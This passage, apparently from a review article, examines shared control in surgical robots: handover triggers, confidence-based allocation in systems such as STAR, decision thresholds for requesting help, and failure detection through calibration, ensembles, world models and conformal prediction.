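The fixture keeps following the instrument even at level 0, where the surgeon can't feel it, so it is already in the right place when the surgeon asks for help. The software also tracks the current step of the task, such as approaching the ring or closing the gripper, and adjusts the fixture to match. The surgeon still selects the level and has to acknowledge every change, up or down.

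Hagmann and colleagues first tested the system with a simulated arm. At level 2, the instrument ran into a second fixture, a virtual wall, and stopped when the wall's resistance balanced the forward force of 2 newtons. In a peg-transfer test, the real robot moved to a ring autonomously. The user then switched to level 1 and guided the ring to its destination while the radius of the dead zone varied. In the suturing test, the robot moved a suturing device to four points on a training pad at level 2, and the user closed the gripper to place each stitch. The user also operated the gripper in the peg-transfer test.

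These tests showed that the method is feasible, but Hagmann and colleagues did not measure workload or compare the system with ordinary teleoperation, and they had yet to run a study with clinicians. An expert also had to design the paths and the sequence of steps by hand.

*An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (Varga, Fritz and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that virtual fixtures help. Participants followed a simulated wire while trying not to touch it. A guiding force that grew in proportion to the error significantly reduced the number of contacts and the time taken. A more complex force, which stiffened progressively, had no statistically significant effect. Workload ratings tended to favour guidance, but this was only a descriptive trend. Varga and colleagues also warn that inaccurate guidance can worsen performance. This matters in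 surgery because anatomy varies, and the surgeon has to work against a fixture that is in the wrong place.

### Triggered by the stage of the task

When software detects that the task has reached a new stage, it can also change who acts. It usually uses camera images and instrument positions to do this. *A supervisory controller for semi-autonomous surgical interventions* (2020) uses functions called observers to turn such data into a logical description of the operation. A change in the description triggers the robot's next behaviour. In *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance* (2024), detecting a new stage triggers the movement of an assisting tool to a preset position.

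In *Human-Robot Shared Control for Surgical Robot...*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the stage of the task to set how much weight the human's and robot's commands each received. A neural network sorted each camera image into one of three stages: moving to the next target, working with both hands, or fine work at the target. The robot controlled the movement between targets, where precision mattered less, and the human did the rest. When the network could not clearly tell two stages apart, the system blended the human's and robot's commands.

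Eight people tried the system on a peg-transfer task. They took 39.3 seconds on average, compared with 45.7 seconds using teleoperation. They also moved the hand controllers about half as far and clutched (disconnected the controllers to reposition their hands) about half as often.

The main risk is that the software recognises the wrong stage. The network's accuracy was 97.7% in the simulator but 93.2% on the real robot, or about one error in every 15 images. If the software mistakes a move between targets for fine work, the surgeon only has to do more. The opposite error is much more serious because it could let the robot move the arm in the middle of a delicate step, and the overall accuracy doesn't show how often this happens.

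Recognition is also likely to be harder in a living patient than on a peg board, and it failed in the live rabbit operations described earlier. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, including many robots triggered by stages, gestures or speech. The results were generally favourable, but 62% of the evaluations used phantoms, and the others used simulations or ex vivo tissue.

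### Triggered by the operator's mental state

A robot could also offer more help when the surgeon is under strain. *Unraveling the Connection* (2025) argues that a surgical robot could monitor the surgeon's mental workload and adjust its level of autonomy when the workload is high. Researchers at Purdue University have tried a limited version of this with an assistant that suctions blood.

*A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* (Barragan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that automates suction according to the operator's mental load. The operator wears an electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which records electrical activity from the scalp, and glasses that track eye movements and pupil size. A neural network uses these signals to classify the operator's mental load as low or high. When the load is high, another network finds pools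 of blood in the endoscope's image, and the robot moves the suction tool in a straight line to the centre of the largest pool. A marker on the operator's display shows where the tool is heading, so the operator can keep the other instruments out of its way.

To train the classifier, the team recorded ten students passing a needle through a simulator. They labelled trials with bleeding as high load and those without as low load. In his thesis on the project, *Controlling Cognitive Demands with Semi-Autonomous Suction Framework for Robotic-assisted Surgery*, Noguera reports an average accuracy of 76% for models trained on a single user. The best model in the 2022 paper reached about 80%.

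The researchers then compared the assistant with manual suction, in which participants pressed a pedal to switch between their main instruments and the suction tool. The paper reports ten participants in its results but eight in its methods.

| Measure | Suction assistant | Manual suction |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 334 seconds | 486 seconds |
| Switches between instruments and suction tool | 0.8 | 11.2 |
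| Time that one of the main instruments was idle | 21% | 48% |
| Workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire (sum of six ten-point scales) | 23.0 | 35.1 |
| Mental load estimated from EEG and eye tracking | 0.527 | 0.585 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the last, so participants reported a lower workload, but the measure that triggered the robot did not clearly show this. Barragan and colleagues suggest that the suction tool sometimes blocked the view and so added to the mental demands. A companion study, *An Adaptive Human-Robotic Interaction Architecture for Augmenting Surgery Performance* (Yang, Barragan and colleagues, 2024), tested the approach on nine surgical trainees. This time, brain activity and gaze suggested a lower workload with the assistant, as did the trainees' own ratings.

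It's unclear how much the mental-load trigger contributed to these benefits. Participants would have had less to do when a robot handled the suction, whatever started it. Noguera describes an earlier experiment in which the assistant, working without the trigger, also reduced completion time and reported workload compared with manual suction. A fairer test would compare the mental-load trigger with one that starts suction when the camera detects blood.

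The trigger has other weaknesses. The classifier needed about 25 seconds of EEG and eye-tracking data for an accurate prediction, which is a long time during heavy bleeding. It also doesn't identify why the load is high, as Barragan and colleagues acknowledge. A surgeon struggling with a difficult stitch might find an unwanted suction tool in the way. If a robot used the same signal to raise its overall autonomy, it might take more control because the surgeon was worried about what it was doing.

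### The mechanics of a handover

Handing over control between the robot and the surgeon can move the instrument unexpectedly. While the robot works autonomously, the surgeon's hand controller may stay where it was, so its position and angle no longer match the robot's. This is called a pose mismatch. Many teleoperation systems link the controller and the robot with a virtual spring. If the link switches on during a mismatch, the stretched spring pulls on both, so the surgeon feels a jolt and the instrument may jump inside the patient.

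In the needle experiment by Ferraguti and colleagues, the mismatch was about 6 mm, 19 mm and 77 mm along the three axes, a straight-line distance of roughly 80 mm. With their spring stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, an ordinary link would have pulled with about 4 newtons when it switched on.

One solution is to line up the controller with the instrument before connecting them. The surgeon then has to wait, perhaps in an emergency, and the system can become unstable if the surgeon grabs the controller too soon. Another solution is to keep the mismatch as a fixed offset, so that the spring starts out relaxed. This prevents a jump, but the surgeon must constantly allow for the offset, and the forces felt through the controller become misleading.

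Ferraguti and colleagues start with the offset and gradually reduce it to zero. The robot holds still while a gentle force draws the surgeon's hand towards the matching position. It begins to respond only when the remaining mismatch is under 10 mm, and the full link returns at about 5 mm. Changing the spring-like linking force in this way can add energy and cause oscillations, so the software keeps a running energy budget and cuts the force if the budget runs too low. In the experiment, the switch produced no spikes or abrupt movements. The method only partly covered rotation because the hand controller could not transmit twisting forces. The team therefore kept the needle's angle fixed.

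The German Aerospace Center's system largely avoids the mismatch because the hand controller moves with the instrument during autonomous motion. When the robot takes over, its motion also builds up gradually.

A smooth transition is still unsafe if the surgeon doesn't know it has happened, so Hagmann and colleagues require an acknowledgement. In the needle experiment, the system switched to teleoperation automatically after the simulated miss. The robot then waited for the controller to line up, but the guiding force might line it up with nobody holding it. A separate confirmation, such as pressing a pedal, would be better evidence that the surgeon was ready, though it would not show how alert the surgeon was.

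The operator and the software may also conflict over whether to hand over control. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) describes this problem: an operator might refuse to give up control in the middle of a manoeuvre, or the software might persist in trying to take it in a critical situation. The paper suggests letting the two negotiate and telling the operator the reason for a proposed switch. In surgery, a robot that stops could likewise display why, for example that a needle has missed its target, before the surgeon takes over.

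## Letting the system's confidence decide who acts

A robot that stops after missing its target has already made a mistake. It could avoid some mistakes by estimating its chance of success before each action and prompting the surgeon to help when this estimate, called the system's confidence, is low. Axel Krieger led the development of one such method for the suturing robot STAR. He explained in Maryland Today's *Tag-team Robot Surgery* that control goes to the surgeon or the robot depending on how well each can perform the next step.

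Engineers had already tried similar ideas outside surgery. In *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, Roehr and Shi proposed that exploration robots change their own autonomy mode according to how confident they are. In *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control*, Owan, Garbini and Devasia (2015) used a machine's uncertainty to set its level of autonomy in a manufacturing task, fitting a peg into a hole. The forces in the operator's hand control changed with that level, so the operator could feel how confident the machine was. The system's tolerance for error improved more than fivefold.

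### When the robot should ask for help

Suppose a robot is about to place a stitch and can either go ahead or ask the surgeon to do it. The better choice depends on four quantities:

- p is the robot's chance of success.
- h is the operator's chance of success.
- C is the cost of a failed stitch.
- c is the cost of interrupting the operator, including the lost time and the effort of taking over.

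If the robot goes ahead, the expected cost is its chance of failure multiplied by the cost of a failure, or (1 − p)C. If the operator takes over, the interruption is certain and the stitch may still fail, so the expected cost is c + (1 − h)C. The robot should go ahead when its expected cost is no higher than the operator's:

(1 − p)C ≤ c + (1 − h)C

Dividing by C and rearranging gives the threshold:

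p ≥ h − c/C

The robot can therefore act even if it is slightly worse than the surgeon, because asking for help has drawbacks too.

For example, suppose the surgeon succeeds 98% of the time and a failed stitch is as bad as 20 interruptions, so c/C is 0.05. The threshold is then 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. If a failure counts as a loss of 100 units and an interruption as 5, calling the surgeon has an expected loss of 5 + 0.02 × 100 = 7. A robot with a 95% chance of success has an expected loss of 5 and should go ahead, but at 90% its expected loss is 10 and it should ask.

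The threshold rises when a failure would be more dangerous. These figures are invented, but they show how far it can move:

| Step | Operator's chance of success (h) | c/C | Robot acts if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice stitch that is easy to redo | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Ordinary stitch | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Stitch beside a major blood vessel | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.975 |
| The same stitch with a poor view | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.895 |

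A failure beside the vessel does ten times as much harm as a failure in an ordinary stitch, while an interruption is no more disruptive. The robot should therefore act alone there only if it is almost as good as the surgeon.

The last row shows a weakness of the rule. A poor view makes the surgeon less likely to succeed, which lowers the threshold, so the robot could go ahead with a 10% chance of failure beside a major vessel. The rule only compares the robot with the surgeon, so it can let the robot act even when neither is good enough. A safer system would also set a minimum chance of success for dangerous steps. If neither the robot nor the surgeon reached it, the team would stop and improve the view.

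The formula also assigns the same loss to a failure whether the robot or the surgeon causes it. A robot's failure may be worse, because the surgeon has to work out what happened before repairing it. If the loss in the ordinary example is 150 units for a robot's failure and still 100 for a surgeon's, the threshold rises from 0.93 to about 0.953.

Watching the robot takes effort too. If w is the cost of watching while the robot acts, the threshold becomes

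p ≥ h − (c − w)/C

With w at 3 units, the threshold in the ordinary example is 0.96. If watching is as much of a burden as being interrupted, the robot should act only when it is at least as good as the surgeon.

The operator's chance of success may also change during the operation. Suppose a surgeon who has been watching for ten minutes succeeds only 94% of the time after suddenly taking over. The threshold in the ordinary example then falls to 0.89. The robot would get more control because the surgeon had become worse at taking over, which would leave the surgeon with even less practice. This all assumes that the robot's estimate of p is accurate, which is far from guaranteed.

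### Cutting a pattern partly covered by blood

*A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (Saeidi et al., 2018) tested confidence-based control on a cutting task. STAR and a human operator followed a flat pattern on samples of pig fat with an electrocautery tool, which cuts tissue with heat from an electric current. Blood covered part of the pattern.

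The task suited shared control because the robot and the operator had different strengths. According to Maryland Today, the robot was steadier and more accurate than a person at cutting a circle or a straight line, and less likely to damage the tissue. But it could not determine where to cut when there was a lot of blood, while a surgeon could rely on judgement and experience.

The researchers first assessed how well the operator and the robot each followed the pattern alone. They used the results to build a confidence model for each, and then an allocation function that converts the two confidences into shares of control. UM Ventures, which commercialises University of Maryland inventions, also says the confidence measures came from separate manual and autonomous runs.

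In the team's later patent, *Confidence-based robotically-assisted surgery system* (Saeidi, Krieger and colleagues, 2024), the operator and the software generate commands for the tool at the same time. The system calculates the allocation function from models of the operator's and the robot's errors, and uses it to produce the shared command.

A simple allocation function, for illustration, would give each side a share in inverse proportion to its usual error:

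robot's share = (1 / robot's error) / (1 / robot's error + 1 / operator's error)

Suppose the robot usually strays 0.5 mm from a visible line and the operator strays 1 mm. The robot's share is 2 / (2 + 1), or about 67%. If blood covered the line, the robot's error might rise to 3 mm and the operator's to 1.5 mm. The robot's share would then fall to about 33%, and the operator would do most of the steering.

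The researchers' shared control improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% over purely manual control and cut the operator's work time to 44% of the manual time. The accuracy gain is modest, so the stronger argument for the method is that it reduced work time without making the cut less accurate.

But work time measures only part of the operator's effort. Krieger told Maryland Today that the human always remains in ultimate control, and work time doesn't include the watching or mental load this involves.

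Confidence models built from earlier runs describe how an operator usually performs when the pattern is clear or covered, so they would not reflect that the operator is tired today or has noticed something unusual in the tissue. Such a model could classify a surgeon's well-reasoned departure from the planned line as an error.

### Asking for help before a stitch

After the cutting experiment, the team tested suturing. In *A Confidence-Based Supervised-Autonomous Control Strategy for Robotic Vaginal Cuff Closure*, Kam, Saeidi and colleagues (2021) had STAR sew artificial tissue that imitated the vaginal cuff, the opening at the top of the vagina that surgeons close after removing the uterus.

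STAR predicted whether it could place each stitch successfully by itself. When its confidence was high, it placed the stitch. Otherwise it prompted the operator to help adjust the stitch's position. The operator and the robot did not steer together this time. The threshold formula still applies, but h is now the chance of success after the operator has helped.

STAR predicted the success of its own stitches with 94.74% accuracy. It placed 85.4% of stitches correctly without help and 98.1% with what the researchers call "an additional 25% human intervention". Compared with an experienced surgeon who closed the same kind of artificial cuff by hand, STAR was 1.6 times more consistent in the spacing between stitches and 1.8 times more consistent in bite size, the amount of tissue each stitch catches.

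The 2021 paper describes the 25% as human intervention. A later paper from the same group, *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure via Model-Based Planning and Markerless Tracking* (Kam, Wei and colleagues, 2023), gives the count as 13 of 52 planned stitches, but describes them as failed placements under the earlier planning method. Most likely, the operator stepped in for these 13 stitches, whether or not every one would have failed.

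The number of requests for each error avoided depends on how many of the 13 would have failed:

| Assumption | Failures expected without help | Failures with help | Errors avoided | Requests per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR fails at its fully autonomous rate of 14.6% | 7.6 of 52 | 1 of 52 | 6.6 | About 2.0 |
| All 13 stitches would have failed | 13 of 52 | 1 of 52 | 12 | About 1.1 |

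The first estimate is safer because it uses the success rate reported for STAR working alone. It implies that about half of the requests were unnecessary, but it is only approximate. No whole number of stitches out of 52 gives 85.4%, so the fully autonomous result must come from a different set of stitches, which may have been easier or harder. The calculation also treats each intervention as one request, but STAR may have made more than 13 requests if the operator sometimes looked at a planned stitch and left it alone.

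Two requests per error prevented is a good rate if errors are serious. In the ordinary example above, a failed stitch was as bad as 20 interruptions, so preventing one failure would be well worth two interruptions. If a failed stitch were only as bad as one interruption, because the robot could pull it out and try again, the requests would do more harm than they prevented.

Only one of the 52 stitches failed, so at least 12 of the 13 that the operator helped with succeeded, as did at least 38 of the 39 that STAR placed alone. The operator's help was therefore reliable too, and STAR seems to have been right nearly every time it went ahead alone.

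However, the number of interventions is an incomplete measure of effort in the same way as work time in the cutting study. It leaves out mental load and the effort of watching while STAR sews alone.

The 2023 system reduced the need for help by planning stitches better. The earlier planner chose where each stitch should go, but it didn't choose the tool's angle or check whether the tool would hit the tissue. The newer one compares a model of the tool's tip with a three-dimensional map of the tissue. It then looks for a position and angle that place the tissue edge between the jaws without pressing the rest of the tool into it. On artificial tissue, STAR placed stitches more accurately and consistently than experienced surgeons using conventional keyhole instruments or a teleoperated robot.

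In the formula, the newer planner raises p, so more stitches clear the threshold. The operator still had a good deal to do, because Kam and colleagues required a human to approve each step of the suturing routine, in which the robot approached the tissue, fired the needle and tightened the thread. Counting only corrections would leave out these approvals.

### Confidence as the strength of assistance

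A system's confidence can also determine how strongly it assists a surgeon who stays in control throughout. *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built on the da Vinci Research Kit.

The software predicts the operator's intentions in two ways. First, a neural network uses the last three seconds of movement to identify the current part of the stitch: positioning the needle, pushing it through, pulling it out or passing it back to the first instrument. The software accepts the network's answer only when its averaged probability exceeds 0.8. The answer determines the robot's target, such as the next entry point. Second, the software uses the force on the hand control to predict where the operator is trying to go. The instrument then moves towards a weighted average of the two targets, much like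 the blended commands described earlier. Lowering λ, the weight given to the robot's target, takes the instrument closer to where the operator seems to be heading.

λ measures the system's confidence in its own cameras, although the paper's title suggests confidence in the prediction of the surgeon's intentions. It rises while the cameras detect at least one of two markers, one on the instrument and one on the phantom, and falls while they detect neither. The surgeon therefore gets more control when something blocks the cameras' view of both markers. This resembles the cutting experiment, except that λ reflects only the robot's reliability, not the operator's.

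The assistance also varies with the part of the stitch. While the operator pushes the needle through, the robot discourages movement along the wound, which could tear the tissue, but leaves the other directions free. While the operator pulls the needle out with the left hand, the robot steadies the right-hand instrument in every direction. If the operator's movement matches none of the four parts, the robot gives no assistance. The operator can also press a pedal to make the robot turn the needle perpendicular to the wound.

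Hu and colleagues first asked eight people with no experience of the robot to move a needle to four entry points on a phantom and insert it. The four using ordinary teleoperation took 61.9 seconds on average, and the four with assistance took 36.1. To treat everyone alike, the researchers raised λ steadily from 0 to 0.8 in every assisted trial, whatever the cameras could see, so the experiment did not test whether confidence was a good way to set the assistance.

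In the main experiment, nine people placed four stitches with each method after eight 20-minute training sessions. Seven had no medical background, one was a medical student and one was a neurosurgeon. None had used a surgical robot before.

| Measure | Method | Novices (average) | Medical student | Neurosurgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in needle angle while pushing | Teleoperation | 28.8° | 22.0° | 34.5° |
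| | With assistance | 7.3° | 4.3° | 2.2° |
| Total suturing time | Teleoperation | 892 seconds | 859 seconds | 1,162 seconds |
| | With assistance | 653 seconds | 725 seconds | 874 seconds |

The novices' improvements in needle angle and in time per stitch were statistically significant. Most of the time saved came from pulling the needle out and passing it back. On the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, the novices rated their effort as lower and their performance as better with assistance. The differences in time pressure and frustration were smaller and not statistically significant.

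The results are encouraging for assistance in general, but the role of confidence is less clear. The largest improvement, in needle angle, probably came in large part from the pedal, since λ affects the instrument's position and not its angle. Teleoperation was also harder than usual, because the researchers deliberately used a flat display and a 50-millisecond delay. They did not test the same assistance with a fixed λ, so some or all of the benefit might have occurred without measuring confidence.

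The network identified the part of the stitch correctly only about 66% of the time in the main experiment, compared with 81% in validation on recordings of an experienced user. Hu and colleagues argue that adjusting λ helps the system cope with a less accurate network, but λ depends on whether the cameras can see the markers, so it would not fall when the network made a mistake. If the network mistook pushing for pulling while the markers were in view, the robot could draw the instrument towards the next entry point with the needle still in the tissue.

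## Whether the system's confidence can be trusted

The robot's chance of success is hardest to estimate accurately with a learned controller, a neural network trained on examples to turn camera images into movements. Such a network doesn't automatically produce a reliable confidence figure, so engineers have to derive one and check it against actual outcomes.

### A worked example of calibration

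A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of success. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a study of general-purpose robots, write the condition as

P(success | stated confidence = c) = c

for every value of c. Of all the actions with a stated confidence of 0.95, for example, 95% should succeed.

Suppose a suturing robot performs 100 actions at a stated confidence of 0.95, and 85 succeed. About 5 actions should have failed, but 15 did, so the robot was overconfident by 0.10. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a robot that really succeeded 95% of the time would do this badly in fewer than one in a thousand such series.

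All 100 actions clear the threshold of 0.93 from the earlier example of an ordinary stitch, so the robot never calls the surgeon, even for the 15 actions that fail. At 100 units each, as in that example, the failures total 1,500 units. Calling the surgeon for all 100 actions, at an expected 7 units each, would have totaled 700.

Engineers could recalibrate the robot by replacing its confidence figure of 0.95 with 0.85. It would then request help with all 100 actions, which is better than never requesting help, but the figure still wouldn't show which 15 were going to fail. To do that, the figure has to be lower before failures than before successes.

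A system can be well calibrated without being able to tell failures from successes. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, a study of robot arms outside surgery, tested a method that gave every run the average success rate. Its calibration error was only 0.017, but it scored 0.5 at telling failures from successes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own method had a larger calibration error, 0.062, but scored 0.876.

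Small experiments can easily miss overconfidence. If a robot succeeds in 17 of 20 actions, its success rate is again 85%, but a robot with a true rate of 95% would do that badly in about one of every 13 experiments of that size. Several of the experiments below had 20 runs or fewer per condition.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

One way to estimate a system's confidence is to train several copies of its network, each from a different random starting point, and measure how much their proposed movements differ. The copies, called an ensemble, tend to agree in situations that resemble their training data and disagree elsewhere.

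Empleo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing*, trained an ensemble of diffusion policies on about 100 computer-generated demonstrations of inserting a needle into a simulated phantom. Each policy is a network that starts with random noise and refines it into a short sequence of movements. The robot follows the average of the proposed movements. The software compares the spread among them with the spread in ordinary runs, and if it is abnormally large, control should return to the surgeon. Most earlier systems switched control based only on the state of the task, and Empleo and colleagues propose using uncertainty as well.

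The simulation tests covered four disturbances: dropping the needle (12 runs), moving the camera to a poor angle (8), moving the phantom before the needle went in (9), and moving it afterward (27). Uncertainty rose clearly when the camera angle was poor and when the phantom moved after insertion. Moving the phantom before insertion often had little effect, which is reasonable because the training data included many phantom positions and the robot could follow the target. More worryingly, when the needle was dropped at step 8, the alarm came only at step 30, possibly because the instrument and the phantom mostly hid the needle from the camera.

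These tests show that the ensemble can react to unfamiliar situations, but not how reliably. Empleo and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. Their alarms used the highest uncertainty across the repeated runs, which probably makes detection look easier than it would be in a single run. The software also displayed its alarms without acting on them, so no surgeon took over.

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Five networks, trained only on a simulated box-shaped object, controlled a da Vinci research robot as it pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. The robot succeeded in all 20 runs under familiar conditions but in only one of 15 under unfamiliar ones, such as a badly chosen grasping point or a fold that needed two separate movements.

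The change in disagreement at the first step was much more informative than the amount of disagreement, which hardly distinguished successes from failures. Disagreement tended to fall further in runs that went on to succeed. Thompson and colleagues used 30 runs to set a threshold for this change and then tested it in 40 more. The robot alone would have failed in 21 of the 40. The threshold triggered a handover to an operator in 19 of those 21 runs and in 4 of the 19 that didn't need one. The operator finished the task by teleoperation each time, and the overall failure rate fell from 52.5% to 5%.

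The researchers had set the threshold using chicken, but it worked on beef without adjustment. It did less well in a two-handed task, where the robot asked for help seven times in ten runs but needed it only once.

### Distance from the training data

Confidence can also depend on how unfamiliar the current situation is. *VLAConf* measures this by giving each moment in the successful demonstrations a set of random labels, each +1 or −1, and training a network to predict them. The network can memorise the labels of a situation that occurs once, but the labels of a situation that occurs 100 times largely cancel out. For a situation that occurs n times, the expected square of each prediction is 1/n, so a large value indicates an unfamiliar situation. The software then uses recorded successes and failures to convert this score into a probability of success.

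In 151 runs on a physical robot arm, the average calibration error was 0.10, the same as in the worked example. It was highest, at 0.16, for folding a towel, the task most like handling soft tissue.

The unfamiliarity of a situation is an imperfect predictor of failure. A robot may handle a new situation well, as when the simulated phantom moved, or fail in a familiar one.

### Prediction error of a world model

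A world model is a network that predicts what the camera should show next from recent images and the robot's commands. If the actual image differs greatly from the prediction, something may have gone wrong.

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a world model for each of four tasks, using only successful demonstrations. Two tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, were simulated. The other two, pulling back synthetic tissue and inserting a shunt (a small tube), used a physical da Vinci research robot. The test set contained 80 successful runs and 320 failed ones, with 20 kinds of failure, such as a dropped needle, blood on the lens or a frozen camera image.

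| Signal | Camera | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model: how unusual the new image is | On the instrument's wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| World model: how unusual the new image is | Fixed | 46.2% | 0% |
| World model: difference from one predicted image | On the instrument's wrist | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| Unfamiliarity of the current view | On the instrument's wrist | 61.9% | 2.5% |
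| Disagreement within an ensemble | Both | 32.2% | 2.5% |

Simple prediction error did badly, perhaps because it penalises harmless variation. Tissue can fold in many acceptable ways, but the model predicts only one. The best method measures how unusual the new image is compared with all the outcomes the model has learned to treat as normal.

The researchers adapted the competing methods themselves, including the ensemble method of Thompson and colleagues, so the comparison may favour their own method. The camera's position also made a large difference. Surgeons normally work with an endoscope, not a camera on the instrument's wrist, so 95.6% may be optimistic for an ordinary operation. The detector caught 98.7% of the failures that the researchers caused deliberately, but only 87.8% of those that occurred naturally.

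When the wrist-camera detector caught a failure, its alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for blood on the lens to 3.4 seconds for a needle in an unfamiliar starting position. An alarm with this delay could limit the damage from a dropped needle, but would come too late to prevent a sudden tear.

### Setting the alarm with conformal prediction

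All these scores need a threshold above which the alarm sounds. Conformal prediction sets it from held-out runs, which the engineers did not use for training. For each task, Huang and colleagues recorded 19 successful held-out runs, noted the highest score in each, and used the largest of these 19 peaks as the threshold. If a 20th successful run is no different in kind from the others, its peak is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a one-in-20 chance of being the highest and setting off a false alarm.

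The general formula appears in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025). For N held-out runs, and assuming no ties,

P(new score ≤ k-th smallest held-out score) = k / (N + 1)

With N and k both equal to 19, the probability is 19/20, or 95%. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1%, engineers would need at least 99 successful runs.

This guarantee limits false alarms in successful runs but doesn't limit missed failures, so even a useless score could meet it. The fixed-camera detector, for example, gave no false alarms but missed more than half the failures.

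The guarantee is also an average over many possible sets of held-out runs. A set of 19 may by chance have unusually low peaks, which makes the threshold too low. The intended false-alarm rate is 5%, but for independent runs with continuous scores, the true rate follows a Beta distribution and has a 13.5% chance of being above 10%.

The formula depends on exchangeability, meaning that the held-out runs and the new run are equally likely to occur in any order. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) proves the guarantee for independent data from the same source and notes that exchangeability is enough.

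### How a new patient can break the guarantee

Suppose all 19 held-out runs come from a patient whose bowel is thin and bleeds little. If the next patient's bowel is thick and inflamed, even good stitches may look unusual, and the alarm could sound far more than 5% of the time. Researchers often call conformal prediction "distribution-free" because it works whatever the shape of the data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) warns that this does not make it robust when the new data come from a different source.

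*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) gives examples from outside surgery. Its conformal predictions should have covered the true outcome 90% of the time, but coverage was lower than that in nearly all cases because the new data differed from the calibration data. A version designed to tolerate limited differences also had coverage below 90% because the differences were too large.

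Several runs in one patient cause a related problem. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023) explain in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* that ordinary exchangeability may not hold when data contain groups or repeated measurements. Nineteen stitches in one patient are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble a stitch in someone else. It would be safer to take one run from each of 19 patients and treat the new patient as the 20th. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends this kind of method to a new group that already has some observations, such as a patient in whom the robot has placed a few stitches. But even with a false-alarm rate of 5% across patients, the alarm could still sound constantly in one patient.

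Engineers can also vary the calibration runs deliberately. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) did this for general-purpose robots by adding clutter and rewording instructions, and the detector became better at identifying failures in changed conditions. For surgical robots, engineers might vary the lighting, bleeding and tissue stiffness, but this would help only with differences they can anticipate and reproduce.

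An experiment with catheters suggests that failure warnings can remain reliable in new anatomy. In *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (Robertshaw, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a robot steered a catheter and guidewire through models of the veins that drain the brain, while a separate network estimated the probability of failure within the next 20 control steps. In simulation, the network gave a warning before 205 of 206 failures, typically about three seconds ahead, and gave false alarms in 16 of 794 successful runs. It worked almost as well in an anatomy it had not trained on, even though the robot's success rate on the harder route fell from 85.6% to 42.0%.

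The warnings were much less reliable in physical phantoms. The robot succeeded in 14 of 20 runs, but the estimated risk often rose during successful runs too. On the harder route, the average estimate was above the 50% warning threshold for much of the later part of the successful runs. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest that the instruments' movement, timing or tracking differed from the simulation. Any of these could change again in a living patient.

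### Missed failures and false alarms

If the alarm misses a failure, the robot may carry on after dropping a needle or tear the tissue further, and an operator who relies on the alarm may notice late. A false alarm adds to the operator's workload, because they have to stop, look for a problem that isn't there and decide whether to continue. Robertshaw and colleagues also warn that a false alarm could make the robot withdraw the guidewire unnecessarily.

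False alarms can harm patients too, by distracting the operator from something more important. Thompson and colleagues therefore propose choosing the threshold that minimises

missed failures + q × false alarms

where q is the chance that a false alarm leads to a failure elsewhere. In their 40 runs, the threshold for position missed 2 failures and gave 4 false alarms. When they added a threshold for rotation, the system missed only 1 failure but gave 9 false alarms. The totals are 2 + 4q and 1 + 9q, which are equal when q is 0.2. The more sensitive setting is therefore better unless more than one in five false alarms causes a failure. They did not measure q, which probably depends on how busy the operator is.

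As a robot becomes more reliable, a larger share of its alarms will be false. The table below illustrates this for 1,000 runs with the best detector from the world-model study, assuming its detection rate stays at 95.6% and its false-alarm rate at 2.5%.

| Robot's failure rate | Failures | Failures detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 50 | 48 | 24 | 33% |
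| 1 in 200 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 84% |

With the more reliable robot, about five in six alarms would be false, so an operator might reasonably start to dismiss all alarms, including the real ones.

### Should confidence decide who acts?

The main argument for using the robot's confidence to set its autonomy is that confidence can change with the situation. A fixed level of autonomy, or a trigger based only on the stage of the task, treats every stitch alike, even if blood covers the tissue during one stitch and not the next. The robot can also signal for help when its confidence is low, so the operator doesn't have to predict its every mistake.

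The evidence suggests that such requests for help can be well targeted. In 300 simulated runs in *VLAConf*, the robot succeeded 88.7% of the time without help. When a more expert controller briefly took over in the 10% of runs with the lowest confidence, the success rate rose to 94.7%. Giving help in a random 9% of runs raised it only to 89.7%. More help was not always better, as the success rate was 92.0% when the expert controller took over in 30% of runs. However, *VLAConf* selected the low-confidence runs from complete recordings, which a robot would not have during an operation.

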